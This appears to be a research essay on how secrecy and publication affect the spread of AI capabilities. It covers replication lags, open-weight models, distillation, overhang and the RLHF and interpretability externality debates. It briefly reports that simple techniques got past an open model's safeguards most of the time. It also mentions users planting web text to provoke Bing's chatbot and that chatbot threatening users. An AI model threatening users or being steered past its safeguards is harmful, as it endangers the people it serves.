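AI can also make a hint more useful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It did this after developers had published the fixes but before users received them. Each fix served as a hint because it showed where the fault was. Reconstructing a training method from a hint is harder, partly because a computer can check an attack in moments but can check a training method only by running it.

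A halt in publication can itself reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### How long copying has taken

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and described the method in a paper. It released only the smallest of four versions, citing the risk of misuse, and kept back the training data and training code. It released the larger versions in stages, the last in November. By then others had copied the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a version by June and decided not to release it. His version turned out to be weaker than the original. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan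 and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a full-sized copy that cost about $50,000 in computing. They had rebuilt the training data from public web pages and adapted another team's code.

The staged release kept the full model from the public for at most six months. This gave OpenAI and others time to look for misuse before the model was widely available. Some groups could have released a copy earlier but chose not to, so the delay depended more on their cooperation than on the difficulty of reproducing the model.

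GPT-3 was a hundred times as large as GPT-2. OpenAI published the method in May 2020 and sold access to the model, but never released the weights. In a 2022 study of how similar models spread, Ben Cottier concluded that the cost of compute had held other developers back most, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering skills. DeepMind had the money and the people, and finished training a stronger model, Gopher, in December 2020, but didn't publish it for another year. Researchers without such resources had to wait until May 2022, when Meta shared the weights of a model the size of GPT-3 on request.

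When AlphaFold 2 won a protein-prediction contest in November 2020, DeepMind shared only the results and a short presentation. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes, a small academic team still came close to reproducing the program within seven months. DeepMind published the full method in July 2021, on the same day the academics' paper appeared.

OpenAI was even more secretive about o1, the reasoning model it announced in September 2024. It did not disclose the training method or release the weights, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on many tests 130 days after the announcement. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that R1 was the first model in a consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning before answering.

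| Result | What the makers kept back | Comparable result elsewhere | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Training data and code, larger weights | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Code and weights | Gopher, trained by December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Code and weights | Meta's model, weights on request, May 2022 | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Full method and code, until July 2021 | Academic team's program, June 2021 | 7 months |
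| o1, September 2024 | Training method, full reasoning, weights | R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The shortest lag followed the most secretive announcement, and the longest followed a published method. Five rows can't establish a rule, but they fit Cottier's conclusion that money matters more than missing information. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars at a time when few organisations would pay for such a run. DeepSeek already had a strong model to apply reinforcement learning to, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

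DeepSeek also knew a good deal about o1. OpenAI had said that it trained the model by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning. It had also published several complete examples of that reasoning and a graph showing that scores rose with more training and more time to think. News reports about a secret reasoning project at OpenAI had circulated since November 2023. Seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm, which it later used for R1. It released a preview of its reasoning model only ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so it had probably started work before then. R1 is therefore good evidence that concealing the details of a method delays rivals only a little once they know roughly what it is, but much weaker evidence about how long the idea would have taken to reappear if OpenAI had said nothing.

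A company can keep a method secret only until a capable rival finds it and decides to share it. DeepSeek found what OpenAI had withheld, then published its own method and weights.

Google DeepMind has nevertheless become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers needed more people's approval to publish. One of its researchers couldn't imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper under the new rules. Rivals who are already close to an idea, as DeepSeek was, may find it themselves before the six months are up. The embargo slows the field most when it covers work so original that nobody else is close, because everyone outside then loses the full six months in which they could have built on it.

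### Evidence from two world wars

None of the AI cases shows how secrecy affects the work that would have followed. The First World War is a better test, because it cut scientists off from one another for reasons that had little to do with their research. Journals stopped crossing the front lines in 1914, and after the war, Allied scientists excluded scientists from Germany and its wartime partners from international conferences and associations for years.

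The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research before the First World War with scientists who had relied on the best research from their own side. Both groups lived through the war, but only the first lost its main source of new ideas. After 1914 that group published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less Nobel-nominated work, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research lost twice as much productivity as those who had depended on the top 3 per cent.

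That last result matters most for AI because it suggests that a large share of later work depends on a small number of excellent papers. Withholding only those papers could cause much of the harm or delay that withholding everything would. But the break in 1914 was far more complete than anything in AI, where researchers change employers, talk to one another and can use one another's products.

The second study examines a case closer to a deliberate policy. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The inventors could not disclose their inventions or file abroad, and the government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross compared these inventions with similar ones that had stayed public. The technical information largely stayed out of view,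 and the secret inventions led to less follow-on invention and reached the market less often. The comparison is less clean than in the first study, because officials chose the inventions they thought most sensitive, and those may have differed in ways the patent records don't capture.

Both studies measure the amount of later work, not when a particular advance happened. People often cite fission research as evidence about timing. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University found that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the measurement. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption, probably because his graphite contained impurities, and the German project relied on heavy water instead. Heavy water was scarce, and the Allies repeatedly attacked the Norwegian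 plant that made it.

In the traditional account, Germany failed to build a reactor because one number went unpublished. The physicist Hans Bethe considered Bothe's mistake decisive. Some historians, among them Mark Walker, doubt this. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle realised in 1941 that impurities might explain Bothe's result, and army officials knew they could use purer graphite but thought it would cost too much, while heavy water seemed obtainable. If these historians are right, publication might have changed very little. In 1942 the German authorities also decided against an industrial effort on the American scale, and publishing the graphite measurement would not have provided the money for one.

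A disclosure three years earlier had a clearer effect. In 1939 Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris not to publish how many neutrons each fission releases. The group published the figure in April, and within days physicists in Germany had written to two government departments about energy and explosives. The news that a chain reaction looked possible alerted the German officials. The graphite measurement was a detail of method, and by the time the Americans withheld it, several countries already had projects that could look for alternatives.

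### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, provide an ongoing measure of how quickly capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows daily and drops when a better open model is released, so a figure for a single date can mislead.

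Averages are a little higher. Epoch AI finds a mean lag of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. Mozilla's fit to METR's time horizons gives 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matches the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open models and put them four to seven months behind. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

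The measured lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. If so, followers' actual lag is about twice the usual estimate.

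All these figures measure past lags. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that someone deciding whether to withhold a model needs a forecast of how long followers will take to reach it. The two lags differ under Mozilla's estimates that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and that of open models every 3.9 months. A past lag of 4.4 months is then 0.8 of a doubling, which open models would cover in 3.1 months. At those rates, they would catch up with closed models in about eleven months.

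There are reasons to doubt that open models will keep catching up with closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds that open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2023, but matched GPT-4o within about seven months. On a set of 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could soon be nine months behind, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

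Part of the lag comes from differences in compute rather than secrecy. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, put together, so those two would need longer to train a comparable model even if nothing were secret. Followers also don't seem to simply wait for a release and copy it. If a training run takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, Moonshot must have started the main run for Kimi K3.1 Pro before the closed model it matched came out. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

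In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. It gave access only to selected organisations that defend software, so that they would have a few months to prepare. In June, Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued that progress in open models had already made the debate over such restrictions moot. About five months after the announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to build attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

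Uren was right that the restriction couldn't last, but in the meantime the defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic is assessing its own decision here, and finding vulnerabilities doesn't fix them. Even so, five months can make a big difference to defenders who know how to use the time.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, without learning how its makers trained it. The rival collects the model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them, and so skips much of the trial and error that led to those answers.

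Distilling a model, which means training another model on its answers, doesn't take much text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on Claude's answers.

DeepSeek tested how much of its R1 model's ability passes to smaller "student" models trained on R1's outputs. On a hard mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 per cent. The losses were smaller on an easier set of mathematics problems but also large on graduate-level science questions. Small students keep some of their teacher's skills and lose others, and a company that tests them only on a benchmark where they do well may not notice the losses.

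For broad ability, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a company needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold disadvantage equals about 17 months of growth. If distillation reduces the need fourfold, the remaining disadvantage is 2.5-fold, or about seven months. This calculation leaves out differences in method, but it suggests that distillation could explain much of why the followers are so close.

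Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, probably isn't the main reason the best of these models do so well. An MIT and Google DeepMind researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* thought distillation alone couldn't explain the performance of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in 2026. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, agrees that copying from Claude was only part of the explanation, and points to the model's 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model had. Reinforcement learning also requires a company to have its own practice tasks and trial runs, which it can't download from a rival's chatbot.

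A company can keep its method and weights secret and still pass on much of its model's ability by selling access, because others can train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Hiding the model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, removes the text that is most useful for this training. Blocking suspicious accounts slows the collection of outputs. Only keeping the model private prevents distillation altogether, but the company then gives up the revenue that pays for its next model.

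### Overhang

When an idea arrives late, the other inputs to progress keep growing in the meantime. Companies go on buying chips, so whoever finds the idea can immediately apply it on a larger scale than would have been possible earlier. The unused potential that builds up during the delay is called an overhang.

On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. These rates give a rough illustration of what a delay would do. If the idea of training models to reason had come a year late, the index would have risen by 6 points that year instead of 14, leaving it 8 points behind. This ignores the small initial jump that reasoning models brought. The gap after the second year would depend on how much of those 8 points the compute accumulated during the delay recovered.

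| Years from start | Idea on time | Late, full catch-up | Late, half catch-up | Late, no catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 2 | 128 | 128 | 124 | 120 |
| 3 | 142 | 142 | 138 | 134 |
| Delay in reaching 142 | – | none | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

Withholding the idea for a year delays later milestones by at most seven months, because other progress continues. If there is a full catch-up, there is no delay, and the index rises 22 points in a single year.

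Christiano has used this argument to defend his work on RLHF. If safety researchers had avoided RLHF, he says, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt afterwards. He thinks this catching up cancels most of the benefit of delay. Similarly, he would rather that the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending that starts low can rise suddenly. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so he values time at that stage more than time earlier.

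The example makes it possible to state when he is right. The late idea gives the world an extra 6.9 months before the index passes 106. Call this gain G, and let c be the share of the lost ground that the field recovers. The catch-up then shortens the passage from 106 to 128 by c·G. If a month in that later stretch is worth w times as much as a month before it, the net benefit of the delay is

G × (1 − c·w)

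If the field later makes up half the delay, and late months are worth twice as much as early ones, withholding the research has no net benefit. If late months are worth only 1.5 times as much, a quarter of the original benefit remains.

People who favour delay reply that time gained early is still useful, because training new researchers, passing laws and working out theory all take years, and little of that requires the strongest models. This is a good reply if the field later makes up only part of the delay, because dangerous systems then arrive later. If the field makes up all of it, they arrive when they would have anyway, and the reply works only if early months are worth more than late ones.

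Nobody has measured c for an idea in AI. It should be high for scale-dependent ideas and lower for ideas that others build on, since a larger budget can't instantly replace the follow-on work people would have done in the meantime. The wartime studies suggest this work is substantial. Slower progress might also discourage investors, leaving less compute available when the idea arrived.

The calculation also assumes that nobody uses the idea during the delay. If a company uses a discovery without publishing it, its own models still improve on schedule. Its rivals fall behind, but the most capable system in the world is as strong as it would have been. If the company also keeps that system private, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year, outside researchers and governments get no extra time before it exists and can't study it once it does.

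## When alignment research also advances capability

OpenAI and DeepMind knew that the methods they withheld made models stronger. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, often can't tell in advance whether their results will also make models stronger. When safety research advances general capability as a side effect, they call it a capability externality.

Safety work can advance capability by making a product usable. Few companies would pay for a chatbot that insults their customers, so a method that stops the insults brings in money for larger models. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could have a similar effect. Amodei mentions assessments that must be explained by law, for which an opaque model is no use. Interpretability can also help engineers design better models by showing them how existing ones work. Finally, safety research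 can draw money and attention to AI, since a demonstration of what a model might do wrong also shows investors how capable it is.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

RLHF is the most disputed case. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible plan for alignment was to have people rate a model's actions and train the model towards the ones they rated highly. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human ratings were too expensive for this. He considered starting with feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use people straight away.

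In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot tried out movements, and a person repeatedly watched two short clips and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

P(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the reward model scores one clip a point higher than another, a person should prefer the higher-scoring clip 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn high scores from the reward model, so nobody had to watch every attempt. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

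RLHF took longer to develop for language models. A mid-2017 prototype used LSTMs and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI finished a first version in 2019, and Christiano then led the team that improved it until it seemed ready for products. After Christiano left in early 2021, Ryan Lowe led the work to use the method in customer-facing models. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

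OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

In January 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF by arguing that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until somebody has built the basic solution. Warnings that RLHF will fail subtly persuade few people if nobody has tried it. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also depend on the same techniques.

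He didn't think RLHF had mattered much commercially. Imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and companies had cruder fixes for the obvious faults. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. In any case, he thought it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

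Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano's defence appeared, disagreed. He said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect as equivalent to $10 billion in extra investment in capability research. He also doubted that others had been about to do the same because, he said, a year and a half after GPT-3 the only other capability-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

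Some of these details were wrong. ChatGPT came from GPT-3.5, a newer and stronger base model, so RLHF was far from the only difference. The interval since GPT-3 was two and a half years, which supports Habryka's case. DeepMind also published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, about two months before ChatGPT. But Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and was one of Sparrow's authors, so Sparrow isn't evidence that a team without ties to OpenAI's safety researchers would have built an RLHF chatbot.

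Christiano's main evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models with the same base. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and the model answers that raters scored highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Christiano saw only modest differences between them on similar tasks. Users' impressions varied. One found 002 unimpressive in conversation and noticed a clear improvement in ChatGPT the day it came out. Another, who used the models most days, saw the big improvement earlier, between the original GPT-3 and 002.

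002 also learned from answers that people had rated, so that comparison tests only what reinforcement learning adds once a company has the ratings. It can't show how a company would have done without them.

Two published experiments are more informative. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, raters preferred models with supervised training (imitation of good examples) to GPT-3, and preferred RLHF models to both, so supervised training produced only part of the improvement. In May 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues, many of them at Meta, trained a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Raters judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65 per cent of the time. This supports Christiano, although the two models started from different base models. The researchers also warned that a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer, and a company selling a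 chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones.

Habryka thought Bing's chatbot showed how much this mattered. Microsoft released it in February 2023, and it soon threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next-best method had produced a chatbot that wasn't economically viable. Another participant in the discussion replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka accepted that poor data might explain the trouble, but he doubted it and suggested a bet.

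Bing is weak evidence for either side. The account of its training was a guess, and the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, so its base model also differed from ChatGPT's. It could search the web, and some users tried to provoke it by planting text there. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns, the kind of crude fix Christiano had in mind, and kept the product online.

On this evidence, a company using only supervised training could probably have released a popular chatbot in late 2022. It would have had more trouble with hostile users, and might have released the product later or with tighter restrictions.

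### From dollars to weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He said that if people made similar claims for GPT-3, OpenAI's existence and Google's decisions, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. He later conceded part of the point, because the variances of independent causes add, rather than their sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since √100 × 10 = 100.

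Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought about half of that might vary from year to year, and half of the variation might depend on which products succeed. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion, of which ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 per cent. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly, and was happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent.

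None of these inputs is a measurement. Microsoft was already negotiating a further investment in OpenAI in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so some of the money that followed would have come anyway.

To compare the harm with the benefit, one has to convert the money into time. If progress were proportional to investment, investing 2 to 5 per cent more for one year would bring later milestones forward by 7 to 18 days. Christiano allowed for diminishing returns and estimated that a one-year increase would bring them forward by less than a week. Overall, he thought timelines would have been one to four weeks longer if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

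Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and that there was some chance ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than the investment figures suggest. He also worried that more companies in the race would make regulation harder. The midpoints of the two ranges, 2.5 and 12 weeks, differ by a factor of about five.

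Only part of ChatGPT's impact is due to RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half to it, and Christiano would attribute less. Half of Christiano's range is half a week to two weeks, and half of Habryka's is four to eight weeks. Assuming that losing a week is as bad as a week of safety progress is good, early work on RLHF was worthwhile if it advanced safety research by more time than it lost.

The attention also helped people who want to slow AI down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, believes advanced AI will very likely cause human extinction if companies rush ahead. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI credited developments such as ChatGPT's release with starting much more discussion of extinction risk, including among policymakers. MIRI gained some hope of an international agreement to halt progress, and put policy and communications ahead of research.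 Such an agreement would be well worth a few weeks of acceleration, but governments haven't made one, and the investment has already happened.

### If others would have built it anyway

Christiano also argued that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he thought had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things, so Christiano thought he would probably have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself concerned about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

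A reader pointed out that if companies would have built RLHF anyway, as this defence claims, safety researchers did little good by building it first, as well as little harm. The defence is also inconsistent with an argument Habryka recalled hearing, that nobody else was likely to do the work. The people who told him this also said RLHF wouldn't speed up AI much.

Christiano answered that developing something earlier or in a different way matters a lot, even if it was going to happen anyway. His team built RLHF before it had much commercial value, and he thinks companies would have built it once it did. Safety researchers can study a method as soon as it exists, but its commercial effect starts only when models are good enough to sell. Suppose safety researchers develop a method in 2019, models become good enough to sell in 2022, and companies would otherwise have developed the method in 2023.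 Safety researchers then have four extra years to study it, while products arrive only one year early. Christiano also thought it was good to steer companies towards a cleaner, more flexible method with a reward that people can adjust.

The argument is sound, but it depends on safety researchers being able to use the extra years. Christiano admitted that most follow-up work to RLHF didn't go well with models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considers this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and worked on methods that suit small models in the meantime. If follow-up research only became possible in 2022, the four extra years for safety research in the example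 shrink to one, which is no more than the products gain.

He thought there was a better case that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train large language models at all. This criticism is separate from the RLHF one, and it would apply to many of the people who later founded Anthropic.

### Interpretability and new designs

In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears. The researchers thought this mechanism might explain much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

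*Interpretability externalities case study* describes two new designs that the work on induction heads helped to inspire. The first, H3, came from a mostly Stanford-based team in December 2022. It uses state space models, which carry a running summary through a text instead of comparing every word with every other. The team tested whether existing state space models could do what induction heads do, found that they did badly, and added components to fix this. Hyena followed two months later. It builds on H3, and its paper also cites the work on induction heads.

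These designs are attractive because they need less computation on long texts. For a text of n words, attention's computation grows in proportion to n², while H3's grows with n·log n. Ignoring constant factors, attention needs about 100 times as much computation at 1,000 words and 6,000 times as much at 100,000. Hyena's designers reported that small models matched a Transformer with 20 per cent less training compute, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, that is nearly three months of progress, if the gain holds for large models and everybody adopts the design.

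Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, said in 2023 that as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had persisted as models grew. That now needs qualifying, because Anthropic's safety research is among the influences on some commercial models. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, introduced Mamba, which simplifies H3's basic block. They too tested their design on an induction task. In late 2025 IBM and Nvidia released language models that combine attention with a later version of Mamba.

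It is much harder to say whether the research made those models arrive sooner. State space models were already improving before anyone described induction heads, and researchers had used similar tests of recall since at least 2016. Without Anthropic's paper, the Stanford team might still have found the same weakness a little later.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the study of attention sinks as another example. Transformers often direct a large share of their attention to the first word of a text, even when that word is irrelevant. According to the essay, sustained study of this and related oddities has led to numerous fundamental improvements. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss models let each attention head learn to attend to nothing, and Alibaba's Qwen team found that adding a small gate after attention largely removed the sinks and made training more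 stable. This is better evidence than H3 that understanding models helps people improve them. But many people who study attention sinks are trying to make models more efficient, so it is weaker evidence that safety researchers are responsible for the improvements.

### Whether to publish it

H3 worried some alignment researchers, and in 2023 Chan and Marius Hobbhahn asked colleagues whether to keep publishing interpretability research. They assumed that better tools would probably help both alignment and capability. They thought interpretability might have been harmless so far only because it didn't yet work very well. They also expected a few results to have most of the effect, so several harmless papers wouldn't show that the next one was safe. They recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first, and publishing widely only what had little potential to advance capability.

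The replies differed. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large, open field and thought secrecy would harm it more than the occasional leak of a useful idea would. He thought the choice of research topic mattered more than the decision to publish, because a project that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, noted that making networks easier to understand usually makes them perform slightly worse, and that this is a reason to publish the techniques for doing it. Lucius Bushnaq thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that this knowledge could lead to massive capability gains. He wanted researchers to set up ways of sharing work confidentially before they needed them. Nate Soares of MIRI ideally wanted a large community whose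 members shared results freely with each other but with no one else.

A reply to the *Interpretability externalities case study* points out a flaw in a common argument for secrecy, that any new insight will help capability research more than alignment research because capability research is easier and has more people. People can probably find several ways to reach an easy goal, so one more may not help, while a single workable approach to a hard goal could help a great deal. Capability researchers would soon have found a replacement for most of what they take from interpretability, but alignment researchers might not have.

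### Two policies of secrecy

MIRI went furthest towards secrecy. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI was looking for basic concepts for describing the alignment problem precisely, and it couldn't predict what else those concepts would lead to. They might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation without making anything faster, in which case it would be best to publish everything. Or they might be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though nobody developed it to classify pictures. Researchers who worried about this said that they avoided whole areas of thought, and that they could think more freely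 in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would get out.

The institute expected the policy to speed up its own research overall, but it also expected substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less outside criticism, and give donors less to judge it by. Outsiders working on the same problems would lose ideas they could have used. The longer it held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely somebody would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

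MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the institute's main project had "largely failed". Progress had been too slow, even though MIRI had adopted secrecy partly to go faster. Soares didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. A lack of money wasn't the cause, since MIRI had received about $6.4 million by December 2020 and held no formal winter fundraiser.

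This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, because most ambitious research fails and there was no open version to compare it with. But outside criticism might have reduced Soares's uncertainty about the cause. Since MIRI published so little of the work, other researchers can't easily tell which approaches to avoid.

In 2022 Connor Leahy, the student who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company that wrote a more detailed policy. Its *Information Hazard Policy* sorts information into three levels: "secret" for named individuals, "private" for a looser group, and "public" for everyone. New technical projects that might conceivably advance capability start as secret. A coordinator, initially Leahy, knows about every project, and anyone who leaks a secret on purpose is fired.

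Conjecture hid its projects even from most of its own staff because a secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that they all do is 0.99^30, or 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each it falls to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent to 4 per cent.

Readers saw practical difficulties. A project could move from secret to private only if every member agreed, so the rules became harder to relax as more people learned the secret. One reader expected researchers to lose months waiting for a busy coordinator to let them consult a colleague. Conjecture admitted that secrecy could be isolating, particularly for employees who mostly socialised with one another.

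Conjecture later reported that many organisations had expressed support for its secrecy policy but that none had publicly committed to anything similar. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. If rivals were making the same discoveries, the policy can't have protected much by then, but outsiders can't check because Conjecture kept its findings secret.

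### A worked decision

Consider a researcher with a finished interpretability result. Publishing it may bring advanced AI forward by some number of days, while withholding it costs alignment research some number of days of progress. Both can be estimated as

days = p × G × k

- p is the chance that somebody turns the result into an improvement.
- G is the size of the improvement, in days of the field's progress.
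- k is the share of that head start that is left when advanced AI arrives, after others have found the idea for themselves and caught up.

For alignment, the example assumes a 50 per cent chance of an improvement worth 20 days, with a fifth of the head start surviving, so withholding the result loses two days of safety progress on average. For capability, "small" below represents the steady view and means a 10 per cent chance of an improvement worth 60 days. "Large" represents the few-ideas view and means a 2 per cent chance of an improvement worth two years, which is roughly Ho and colleagues' estimate for the Transformer. All the probabilities and shares are invented for illustration.

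| Possible capability idea | Acceleration if others soon find it (k = 5%) | Acceleration if they don't (k = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 days | 3 days |
| Large | 0.7 days | 7.3 days |

If a day of extra time is worth the same as a day of safety progress, the researcher should publish whenever the acceleration is less than two days. With these numbers, that means publishing if others would soon find the idea and withholding it otherwise, on both the steady view and the few-ideas view. The choice between those views only changes how much is at stake.

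The calculation assumes a 2 per cent chance that publishing inspires a large idea, and a different chance can reverse the result. If others would soon find the idea anyway, publishing becomes harmful when the chance is above 5.5 per cent. If they wouldn't, publishing becomes worthwhile when the chance is below about 0.5 per cent. Nobody can reliably tell such small probabilities apart before publication, so on the few-ideas view the calculation gives little guidance.

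Governments and companies can also use extra time to prepare, so a day of delay may be worth more than a day of alignment research. If it is worth three times as much, the researcher should withhold even the large idea that others would soon find. The researcher should withhold the small idea only if a day of delay is worth almost seven times as much.

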